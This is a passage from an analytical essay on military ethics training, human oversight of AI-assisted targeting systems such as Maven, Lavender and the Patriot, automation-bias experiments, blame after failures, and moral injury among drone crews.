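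More than half of the soldiers agreed that the training "gave the impression that all soldiers are committing ethical violations", a result that got little attention. Perhaps many of them were ticking "agree" for every statement, in which case their praise for the training is less reliable. If they meant it, the training might have made misconduct seem normal.

A better design was possible without denying anyone the training. The surveys drew on companies from five battalions. The general could have randomly chosen half of those companies to train in December and the other half to train in April, and surveyed everyone in March, when both halves would have been at the same stage of the war. Soldiers in different companies talk to each other, so the untrained half might have picked up some of the training, and a commander who thinks the training prevents abuse may not want to delay it. But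 the Army would have learned much more from even a short delay.

The training probably did some good. Several measures improved together, and the drop in property damage was large and still visible after three months. Any estimate of how much the training contributed is a guess, and nobody knows whether the improvement lasted until the soldiers' next deployment.

### Orders or values?

The film sessions combined rules with talk about values, and the Red Cross has changed its mind about how to mix the two. Its 2004 study, *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, drew on interviews with fighters in several countries and on research in psychology. Most fighters accepted that they should spare civilians, but many justified exceptions by saying that the enemy had done worse or that the civilians they faced were helping the other side. Psychologists call this moral disengagement. The study also stressed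 how strongly fighters conform to their group and obey their leaders.

It concluded that armies should teach the law as a set of clear limits, backed by orders and punishment, and rely less on appeals to conscience. A soldier can more easily convince himself that burning a house is compatible with compassion than that an order not to burn houses permits it.

*The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) studied armed organisations ranging from centralised armies to loosely organised groups and village fighters. It found that the law restrains people better when they connect it with values they already hold. A soldier who spares prisoners because his unit regards killing them as shameful may still spare them when no officer is present. The study still supported training and punishment in centralised armies, and recommended testing soldiers under stress instead of just teaching them in a classroom.

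The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The earlier one concerns values that bend under pressure, and the later one concerns rules that nobody enforces. Which problem matters more depends on supervision. Olsthoorn notes that rules are mostly ineffective when there are no witnesses. An infantry patrol in a remote village may have none, but software records much of what a drone crew or a targeting officer does, so an army willing to check the records can enforce rules on them more easily.

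In work published in 2022, the political scientist Andrew Bell compared cadets at West Point, who spend four years inside a military academy, with cadets who trained for the Army at ordinary universities. He found evidence that West Point's more intensive training strengthened support for restraint towards civilians. This lends some support to the view that character takes years to form, but cadets choose where to apply, and West Point may attract people who already favour restraint. The evidence is also about attitudes, and cadets who say they would accept more danger to protect civilians have not yet had to do so.

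In earlier work on Uganda's civil wars, which deals more directly with conduct, Bell argued that an army's culture helps explain how its fighters treat civilians. But an army with a culture of restraint usually has other advantages, such as better discipline and leaders who want public support, so it is difficult to say how much the teaching contributed.

### Character or circumstances?

Some philosophers, known as situationists, doubt that ethics training can work by improving character, because they doubt that character has much influence on conduct. Gilbert Harman and John Doris made the best-known versions of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

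1. If people had robust virtues, such as compassion, they would behave compassionately in many different situations.
2. Experiments show that small and morally irrelevant changes in a situation have large effects on behaviour.
3. So few people have robust virtues, and an army cannot expect to predict or improve conduct by means of them.

In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at a theological seminary to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Help was offered by 63 per cent of the students who had plenty of time, compared with 10 per cent of those who were late. Some students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured man, but the topic made no clear difference to whether they helped.

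Thinking about the right example just beforehand helped much less than having a few minutes to spare. This finding is uncomfortable for anyone who teaches ethics to soldiers, especially to officers who have to approve targets quickly.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s suggest that colleagues also influence whether people obey. In his basic version, 65 per cent of volunteers followed an experimenter's instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 10 per cent continued to the end. Similarly, the sergeant who insisted that the "parcel" on the motorbike was a child may have made it easier for the rest of her crew to hold back.

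Warner and colleagues found that soldiers who had seen more combat were more likely to have mistreated noncombatants. Each extra point on their combat scale, which ran from 0 to 45, raised the odds by about 7 per cent. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored 11 points higher on average than the others, which would roughly double the odds. Post-traumatic stress disorder made no difference once the researchers had taken combat into account. They did not measure virtue, so their results cannot show that it mattered less than combat.

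Some virtue ethicists reply that Aristotle never thought full virtue was common, so it is no surprise that most people fail these tests. This protects the theory but is of little use to an army, which has to recruit thousands of ordinary people.

The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar argued in 2004 that situationists misunderstand character because they treat a virtue as an isolated habit of helping or not helping, while the ancient philosophers thought it involved a person's reasoning about the whole situation. A student who hurried past the man in the doorway might have been trying to keep a promise to the people waiting for him. That would be a mistake of judgment, which practice might correct. The reply is fair, though it is hard to believe that so many of the hurried students were reasoning carefully.

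Another reply is that character predicts conduct better over many occasions than on any one. An honest person may tell a lie on a bad day and still lie much less over a year than a dishonest one. This matters for operators because an officer may approve or reject hundreds of targets. If one officer is slightly more careful than another, the difference will not show in a single decision, but it could save many lives over a campaign.

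Virtue ethicists and situationists predict different things about training. If virtue ethicists are right, a single session should do little, because people acquire virtues through long practice, but soldiers who have acquired them should keep them when they move to a new unit or kind of mission. If situationists are right, training should work when it changes a soldier's surroundings, for example by showing him what his sergeant expects, and the benefit should disappear if he gets a worse sergeant.

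The quick improvement in Iraq fits the situationist view better, since no Aristotelian would expect 90 minutes of training to give a soldier a new character. Warner and colleagues thought that the choice of films hardly mattered, and that the programme succeeded because leaders talked with their soldiers and changed the culture of their units. An Aristotelian could reply that most of the soldiers were already decent and needed only a reminder from somebody they respected. The Army could have tested whether the soldiers themselves had changed by following those who later transferred to units without the training, to see if they still behaved well under leaders who did not care.

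Olsthoorn does not settle the dispute, but he wants ethics courses to cover the conditions that make bad conduct more likely, such as tiredness and the dehumanisation of the enemy. He says the advice social psychologists sometimes give, to avoid morally challenging situations, is little help to a drone operator. But a crew that knows how tiredness affects people can ask for relief, and a commander who knows it can shorten the shift. Shortening the shift is probably more reliable, because it does not depend on tired people noticing that they are tired.

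### Training people who work with AI

The troops in MHAT IV and in Warner's study mostly met civilians face to face, and Bell's cadets had not yet led anyone in war. None of this research measured what operators of AI systems did after ethics training, so an army has to guess how far the results apply to a targeting cell.

Some of the content would have to change, because the clips from *Platoon* are about rage, while an officer working through a list of targets is more likely to be hurried or bored. Olsthoorn thinks that drone pilots probably face less peer pressure than other soldiers, and that some of the usual dangers may affect them less. But they face other dangers that the film sessions never mentioned, such as old data that looks new and superiors who want the list finished quickly. The course would also have to include training against automation bias, the habit of accepting what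 the machine suggests.

It also helps to know what kind of failure the training should prevent. Olsthoorn uses the military ethicist Stephen Coleman's distinction between a dilemma, in which a person does not know what is right, and a test of integrity, in which he knows but is tempted or pushed to do otherwise. Clear rules can turn a dilemma into a test of integrity. The soldiers in Iraq who did not know how to respond needed knowledge, and their number fell by more than half after the training. Lack of knowledge was mostly not the problem for the soldiers who would not report a comrade. The senior commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike faced a test of integrity, and another lesson on telling civilians from combatants would not have helped them much.

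Operators should be easier to study than infantry. Warner and colleagues had to ask soldiers whether they had damaged property, but a targeting system could log how long an operator looked at an image and whether he asked for a newer one or stopped the strike.

A useful trial might randomly assign 200 officers to an ethics course or to the same number of hours practising with the software. Months later, all of them would work through a simulated shift of 100 targets, ten of which they should reject, including a school with an outdated database entry. Near the end of the shift, a senior officer would tell them to hurry. The researchers would count how many of the ten each officer rejected, and also how many lawful targets, because an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

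Vallor doubts that a simulator can reproduce the gravity of a real decision, and officers may find it easier to defy a superior in a simulator because they know nobody will die. Reviewers could check the simulator results against recordings of real operations, without knowing which officers had taken the course. The trial would still leave out the commanders who set the pace of operations, unless some of them also took the course and the test.

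## Whether an operator can exercise judgment over a fast system

Ethics training can help an officer reject a bad target only if her job gives her a real chance to reject it. American commanders say that a person always makes the final decision to attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that human supervision turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions because machines act too quickly and people trust them too much. Both claims could be true, since a person can make the final decision without thinking about it.

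### What a veto requires

An officer who has to approve or reject a building that software has proposed as a target needs enough time to look at the evidence and to ask for more if it is unclear. She also needs information from outside the software's own sources. A recent satellite image might have saved the school in Minab, but ten extra minutes with the outdated database entry would not have.

The operator must be able to read that image and know where the software tends to fail, which is why Vallor worries about supervisors who have never made such decisions themselves. She also needs permission to refuse, and "I don't know yet" has to count as a refusal. If the attack goes ahead unless she objects within 30 seconds, her doubt has the same effect as approval.

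None of these conditions can make up for the lack of another. A brave officer with no second source of information has no basis for an objection, and an excellent analyst with five seconds to decide will mostly be guessing.

Permission is the hardest condition to check from outside, because an officer may be formally free to refuse and still have good reasons not to. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that commanders who trust their own judgment and turn out to be wrong may look negligent or reckless, while those who follow the software can say they used the most advanced tool available. An officer may therefore find it safer for her career to agree with the machine even when she thinks it is probably wrong.

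The officer can also veto only the options that appear on her screen. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow a commander's options long before she knows anyone has made a choice, and blames institutions that value speed over deliberation. If the software offers only weapons that could hit the building now, the officer can reject the building as a target, but she may not think of waiting until evening, when it will be empty.

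### Seconds per target

The average time available for each target is easy to calculate:

seconds per target = (officers × hours each works × 3,600) / (targets × officers who must check each one)

This table assumes that each officer works 12 hours a day and does nothing else, that one officer checks each target, and that targets arrive evenly.

| Targets per day | 1 officer | 5 officers | 20 officers |
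|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 min 24 s | 1 h 12 min | 4 h 48 min |
| 1,000 | 43 s | 3 min 36 s | 14 min 24 s |
| 1,714 | 25 s | 2 min 6 s | 8 min 24 s |

The first row uses a rate from *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), which describes a hypothetical AI system that produces 50 targets a day where a traditional process might find 100 in a year. The second is roughly the American rate on the first day of the war with Iran. The third equals 12,000 a week, the most that Ukraine's Avengers software identifies, according to The Cipher Brief.

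Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes, including finding a new image and comparing it with the old one. Checking a thousand targets would then take about 167 hours, or 14 officers each working a 12-hour shift. If two officers had to check each target separately, the army would need 28, which seems a small number for a force that can attack a thousand targets in a day.

But armies often buy this software to save staff. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that 20 people in an American corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the larger group presumably did work that no longer needs doing. But if the army puts none of the staff it saves back into targeting, fewer people are left to notice a mistake.

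The averages also understate the number of officers needed. If half of the thousand targets arrive in the first three hours, the army needs 28 officers for that period, even with only one check per target. Officers would also get tired comparing images for 12 hours, so the real number would be higher.

Adding officers does not give an air defence team more time to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile. If the missile will arrive in 60 seconds, a team of 20 still has only 60 seconds. An army can allow more time for decisions about most planned attacks by adding staff or attacking less, but it cannot do this for air defence.

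Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany raise a different worry about pace that would remain even if officers had plenty of time. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they could not find or hit them all. Software that finds many more removes this limit. An officer who checks the targets one at a time may correctly find nothing wrong with any of them, and the army may still destroy much more of a city than it once could have. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest, as one possible remedy, presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

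### What the experiments measured

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a preprint published in a journal the following year, reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify military aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right.

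Horowitz and Kahn measured each person's background in AI with two quiz questions and questions about familiarity and experience. Their model predicts that people with the least background would change their answers 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. This rises to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and falls to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. An army might conclude that a short introduction to AI could make its officers more likely to rely on it.

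Changing an answer is not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, respondents correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance. A person who is mostly guessing may be wise to take advice. The results at the top of the scale are also probably based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, including those with right advice, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. For rounds with wrong advice, a model that adjusted for practice scores, AI background and other differences predicted that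 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of civilians would follow it.

The cadets' training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets had chosen a military career and took the test three years after the civilians. They were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent. The model adjusted for that difference, though probably not perfectly. In the model, AI background had no detectable effect on whether people followed wrong advice, which weakens the case that a middle level of knowledge is dangerous. However, the model allowed only for a linear effect, so it could have missed a curved one.

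The cadets cared more about what they were told about the adviser's testing than about whether it was a person or a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the testing was good. But in the experiment, the advice was no more accurate when the adviser was described as extensively tested. An officer whose army exaggerates how well it has tested a system could be misled in the same way.

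The study also tested for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. It reports that both groups refused correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is probably much too high. The 702 civilians had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to count rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept her answer would then be counted as refusing correct advice. The result for wrong advice does not have this problem, because nobody could switch to a wrong answer without first giving the right one.

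### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a military decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, says participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was larger when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

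He says they found no evidence of automation bias, but calls the work a single study with clear limitations. The study does weaken the common assumption that soldiers defer to machines, at least when each decision feels important. But the comparison shows which source soldiers preferred, not whether they noticed bad targets. A soldier could be warier of software than of an analyst and still approve too many strikes from both. More detail could also make matters worse if it were wrong. Three more facts from the database that listed the school in Minab as a military facility might only have made an officer more confident.

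Character may have mattered too. According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, people using the same interface would still judge differently. This is a correlation, and the study did not try to make anyone less vengeful.

In another experiment, reported in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees played a gunner protecting colleagues. They watched clips in which somebody pulled out a weapon, a phone or a camera, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had AI labels, which could be wrong. The labels made no significant difference, either with clear footage (54 trainees) or with blurred footage (27).

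With such small groups, the study could have missed a moderate effect. More strikingly, the researchers' model estimated that, for one set of clear clips, trainees would decide correctly about 94 per cent of the time when a man in uniform had a rifle, but only 32 per cent when he had an unusually shaped camera, because they usually shot him. Paying attention to a correct label could have prevented this mistake. Trainees mostly remained confident even when they were wrong, and were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear footage, so an officer's feeling of certainty is a poor guide to whether she should overrule the software.

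### When the software is usually right

The people in these experiments had not spent months watching the same software get nearly everything right. In the aircraft tests, the advice was wrong about half the time, so respondents had good reason to keep checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If one target in 200 is wrong, an officer may approve several days' worth of targets before the first wrong one appears, and she may have stopped checking by then.

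The aircraft tests also measured only errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice from a machine. An error of omission happens when a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Minab looks more like an error of omission, if Bloomberg's sources are right that staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence. The staff may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was current.

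The experiments support the conclusion that soldiers do not automatically obey AI and that some resist wrong advice better than civilians do. They cannot show how an experienced officer behaves late in a shift, when the system is good and a superior wants the list finished.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. A Patriot also wrongly tracked a third aircraft, whose pilot bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The official evidence comes from a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The task force published a summary of its report, but the full version is classified.

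MIT Technology Review quotes the task force's finding that the batteries worked largely automatically and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". This arrangement was designed for heavy missile attacks. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed very badly. The batteries also had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly flights and could in theory have told them to hold fire.

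Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) show that one officer in the crew identifies the target and decides whether to attack, and an assistant fires the missile. But The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the crew had 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching dot was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile.

More courage would probably not have helped much, because the officer's equipment gave her little help in telling the Tornado from a missile. Holding fire would have been right for the Tornado, but with a real missile it could have killed the people she was protecting. Better identification equipment and a working link to the radar planes would have given her something to base a refusal on. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the task force said the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled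 that nobody had properly fixed it. Much of the responsibility therefore falls on the people who had years to fix it, rather than on those who had a minute to decide whether to fire.

Commanders could also have slowed the firing decision by requiring crews to get outside confirmation before firing at a lone target, once it was clear that the heavy attacks were not coming. Patriots appear to have shot down only nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion, while friendly aircraft flew many thousands of missions. SpaceNews reports that the task force wanted crews to have a greater role in choosing targets. A greater role alone would have achieved little, because crews would have made more decisions with the same poor information.

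A human veto can also make things worse. Kahn and colleagues say that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. If that is right, accepting it would have saved the 290 people on board.

A more recent case is still unclear. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, whose crews all survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but later reports, summarised in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, suggest that a fighter pilot responding to Iranian drones fired the missiles. If so, having a trained person in the cockpit did not prevent the same kind of mistake.

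### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The evidence about Israel's Lavender system is weaker, because it comes mostly from anonymous sources and the military disputes it. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the software had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man. The sources said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They also said the army had allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

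The Israeli military answered that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence sources, and said analysts had to verify each target independently. It also said its officers assessed the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike.

Outside researchers disagree about which account to believe. Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting by the Washington Post and think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. *Black Box Warfare* repeats the reports of 20-second approvals in a passage that a reader quotes on Schneier on Security. The same reader wonders whether soldiers in the study were more careful because they knew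 researchers were watching. That is possible, and the soldiers probably also felt less pressure than officers in the first weeks of a war.

If +972's figures are right, spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would have taken one officer about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. Ten officers working 12 hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each name in about 51 days. An army willing to wait could therefore have checked the names seriously, and there was usually no incoming missile that required a faster decision.

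A more conscientious officer might have spent ten minutes on each name and rejected some of the wrong ones. She would have finished about 72 names in a shift where her colleagues could finish more than 2,000, and somebody would have noticed. The software could have protected her by requiring every officer to enter evidence from a second source before it accepted an approval, so that her colleagues would have had to slow down too.

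Neither change would have affected how many civilians the army was reportedly willing to kill. An officer could have correctly confirmed that a man was a junior militant and then approved a strike that killed his family. If Kahn and colleagues are right that commanders had set the limits on civilian deaths, those commanders made the judgment that mattered most. The officer could have refused to take part, which would have taken great moral courage, but the limits would still have applied to everyone else.

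### Drones in Ukraine

The Avengers software searches drone and camera footage for Russian equipment and troops. At 12,000 identifications a week, one post staffed around the clock would have about 50 seconds for each. The Cipher Brief reports that people still validate the targets and decide where to send scarce munitions, and that Ukrainian officials describe the software as a filter. The article raises the question of when exhausted analysts start approving recommendations they cannot properly review, but gives no figures for how long analysts take or how often they reject a recommendation.

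Fifty seconds may also be less worrying in Ukraine than in Gaza. The country does not have enough munitions to attack everything Avengers finds, so many identifications never lead to a strike. On much of the front line there are few civilians, and a Russian tank is easier to recognise than a militant without a uniform. Fifty seconds would be much less adequate in an occupied town.

Staffing is a more serious constraint for Ukraine than for the United States. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the troops they should have, and that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. A commander in that position cannot easily assign 14 people to check images. The defence minister wants to let pilots work from anywhere in the country, which might improve their judgment as well as their chances of survival, since a pilot who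 is not hiding from Russian drones can take a second look. His longer-term aim is full drone autonomy, which would remove the pilot's second look.

In a mass drone attack, a person may be unable to approve each Octopus interception in time, and the attacking drones that get through may kill civilians. The useful human decisions come earlier, when somebody sets the area where Octopus may fire and keeps friendly aircraft out of it. The Patriot cases show the danger of making those decisions with poor information about friendly flights.

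No documented mistake by Avengers or Octopus is comparable to the Tornado or Minab cases, so nobody can say whether better character, design or pace would have prevented one. Ukraine's experience shows that armies under pressure do use software that produces more targets than a small team could examine closely, though the evidence so far doesn't show how much the quality of their decisions has suffered.

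### Who gets the blame

If an Octopus supervisor has half a second to stop a shot and fails, and a friendly pilot dies, an investigation may find that she had a working veto and did not use it. She would then be in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone". Elish argues that blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

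When a machine takes over most of the work but an organisation keeps a person formally in charge, she has less control but the same responsibility. After an accident, investigators can easily find what she did or failed to do. The design choices that left her helpless are harder to trace because many people made them years earlier.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made the accident worse, and they received much of the early blame. They did make mistakes, but better character would not have helped them know the valve's position.

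The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone are opposite failures. In a responsibility gap, nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm, while in a moral crumple zone, an institution unfairly holds someone responsible. A "human in the loop" rule could turn a responsibility gap into a moral crumple zone by ensuring that a named person has always approved the action.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. The published findings on the Patriot focus on the automatic protocol, the identification equipment and the missing communications. The Modern War Institute warns that a commander can even blame the machine to avoid responsibility. Who or what gets blamed probably depends on rank and on who runs the investigation.

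Fair investigators would ask whether the operator had the time, information, training and permission to refuse. If she had them all and did not look, she deserves blame. If she lacked any of them, the investigators should find out who decided to put her in that position and whether that person knew what she lacked.

### Operators who stopped a mistake

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the satellite warning.

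Petrov had a few minutes to decide, and he could check the warning against ground radars, which did not confirm the launches. He was an engineer who knew the system was new and had doubts about it, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. His job allowed him to report his own assessment instead of passing on the computer's. He later said he had still not been sure. Much of the story comes from his own recollections, and other Soviet officers might have stopped a response if he had reported an attack, so calling him "the man who saved the world" may be an exaggeration. But he did correctly reject a machine's warning when most people would have found it hard.

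American officers had done something similar on 9 November 1979, when computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack. Somebody had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite sites directly, learned that the sites had detected nothing, and concluded that there was no attack. This case depended less on one man's character, because the officers could check the raw sensors without going through the computer that showed the attack, and they knew they were supposed to.

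The acting sergeant who saw a child where her drone crew saw a parcel is a smaller example, although she corrected people rather than software. In all three cases, someone had evidence independent of the mistaken source, could speak up, and did not have to judge a thousand targets that day.

These cases show that supervision can work, but not how often it does. A mistaken strike may lead to an investigation and news reports, while a strike that an officer stops usually goes unreported. Critics of human supervision therefore have more examples to cite than its defenders, whatever the true success rate.

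Armies could provide better evidence by publishing how many proposed targets their officers reject. A rejection rate close to zero might mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking. A separate team could find out which by re-examining a random sample of approved targets with fresh images and no deadline. It should also re-examine some rejected targets, since officers can be wrong to reject them.

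## Moral injury among operators, and whether autonomy reduces it

An officer who approves a bad target may learn weeks later who was in the building, and she may have to live with that knowledge for decades. Some people hope autonomous weapons would spare her this. The defence analyst Paul Scharre suggests in *Army of None* that if machines did the killing, fewer soldiers would "presumably" suffer moral injury, though he does not conclude that armies should use such weapons. Nobody seems to have measured moral injury among people who supervise autonomous weapons. The closest evidence comes from drone crews, and most studies of those crews did not measure moral injury.

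### What the term means

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced the term "moral injury" in the 1990s, after treating American veterans of the Vietnam War. He defined it as "a betrayal of what's right" by somebody with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues gave more weight to the soldier's own part, defining the injury as the result of doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about "acts that transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". An officer who helped to plan the Minab strike could meet both definitions, since she had a part in killing children and her superiors reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence.

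Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) typically starts with fear. Shay thought it described soldiers who had adapted sensibly to people trying to kill them and could not drop those habits once they were safe. A veteran with PTSD may swerve around roadside rubbish because it might hide a bomb, while one with moral injury may drive calmly past it but feel unable to pick up his daughter because he thinks he no longer deserves to be a father.

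Moral injury and PTSD overlap. Alexander cites clinical researchers who find guilt, shame and loss of trust in both, but who associate flashbacks and a strong startle response with PTSD, and sorrow and alienation with moral injury. One person can have both. *Moral Injury, Moral Identity and Warfighting* questions whether the usual account separates them at all, because on that account the most damaging moral injuries would seem to be a kind of PTSD.

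Moral injury is not a diagnosis in the American Psychiatric Association's manual of disorders. In September 2025 the association added moral problems to a category that had covered only religious and spiritual ones. The category lets a clinician record why somebody needs help without diagnosing a disorder.

### From 47 per cent to less than 1

Since moral injury is not a diagnosis, researchers cannot count cases from medical records. They use questionnaires, which usually ask whether something violated the person's moral beliefs and how much it still troubles them. The two answers can differ greatly.

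*The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* reports a survey of Swedish veterans in which 504 people, or 26 per cent, said they had been in a morally challenging situation on deployment. Only eight scored above the cut-off for moral injury. The paper gives this as 1.6 per cent, which is their share of the 504, but they were about 0.4 per cent of all the veterans surveyed.

Other surveys produce much larger numbers. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* cites a survey of 1,232 American veterans, health workers and first responders in which 47.3 per cent reported a potentially injurious event. A meta-analysis, *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, found clinical levels of moral injury in 45 per cent of health professionals, on a scale designed for them, but could not pool some of the scales across occupations. The reported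 rate of moral injury in a group might therefore be almost half or close to zero, depending on whether researchers counted events or lasting symptoms and which questionnaire they used.

### What researchers found in drone crews

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of US Air Force drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft. They found no significant difference in diagnoses across 12 mental health outcomes, according to Psychiatric News (2013). A team led by the psychologist Wayne Chappelle instead asked drone personnel about PTSD symptoms. The team's 2019 paper, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, covered people who had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened.

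| Study | Sample | Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto and Webber, 2013 | 709 drone pilots, 2003 to 2011 | Diagnoses and counselling in medical records | 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft | Any outcome: 8.2% against 6%, with no significant difference after adjustment |
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2014 | 1,084 drone operators | Symptoms of PTSD | Earlier studies of returning troops (10 to 18%) | 4.3% |
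| Chappelle and colleagues, 2019 | 715 drone personnel who had watched a traumatic event | Symptom criteria for PTSD | Personnel in the sample without those symptoms | 6.15% |

None of these studies measured moral injury. Alexander writes that drone crews suffer PTSD and moral injury at rates as high as other aircrew or higher, but the first study he quotes, by Otto and Webber, can support only the claim about diagnoses. Later record-based research has the same limit. Kieffer and Stahlman, in *Mental Health Disorders, Behavioral Health Problems, Fatigue and Sleep Outcomes* (2021), extended the period to 2019 and added non-pilot crew, sleep disorders and fatigue, but a morally injured sensor operator who never saw a doctor would still not appear in the data.

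Medical records probably also miss some ordinary illness, because a pilot who reports a mental health problem may have to stop flying. Such underreporting could occur in both groups of pilots, so it would not necessarily bias the comparison between them. Both groups had lower recorded rates than the rest of the Air Force, but underreporting makes it harder to conclude that pilots are healthier.

The symptom surveys suggest that drone crews have less PTSD than troops returning from a war zone, which is not surprising, since crews in Nevada are not under fire. The rate rose from 4.3 to 6.15 per cent, but the later sample included only people who had watched a traumatic event, so the rise does not mean that crews were getting worse.

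According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), the odds of PTSD symptoms were higher for people who worked 51 hours a week or more. The number of events in which bystanders died and a sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death also predicted symptoms. This looks a lot like moral injury, although the researchers recorded it as PTSD. But only about 44 people in the sample met the criteria, and people who are already unwell may blame themselves more in retrospect, so the study cannot show that feeling responsible caused the symptoms.

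### Analysts and Ukrainian pilots

Intelligence analysts may watch the same video as a drone crew without ever firing. Some enlisted analysts in the US Air Force have described post-traumatic stress and fatigue, but personal accounts do not show how common these problems are. Comparing drone crews who carry out strikes with crews who only watch gives a rough idea of the effect of firing. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that crews who carry out strikes have more guilt and shame, while rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ much. If this is right, a study that counts only PTSD will miss most of the psychological harm that killing adds.

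The review should be read with caution. One of its tables lists social isolation as a protective factor, although the text describes it as a danger. The review also gives a PTSD rate of 8.2 per cent for US Army drone operators, the same figure Otto and Webber found in Air Force pilots for all 12 outcomes combined. The match may be a coincidence, but it needs checking.

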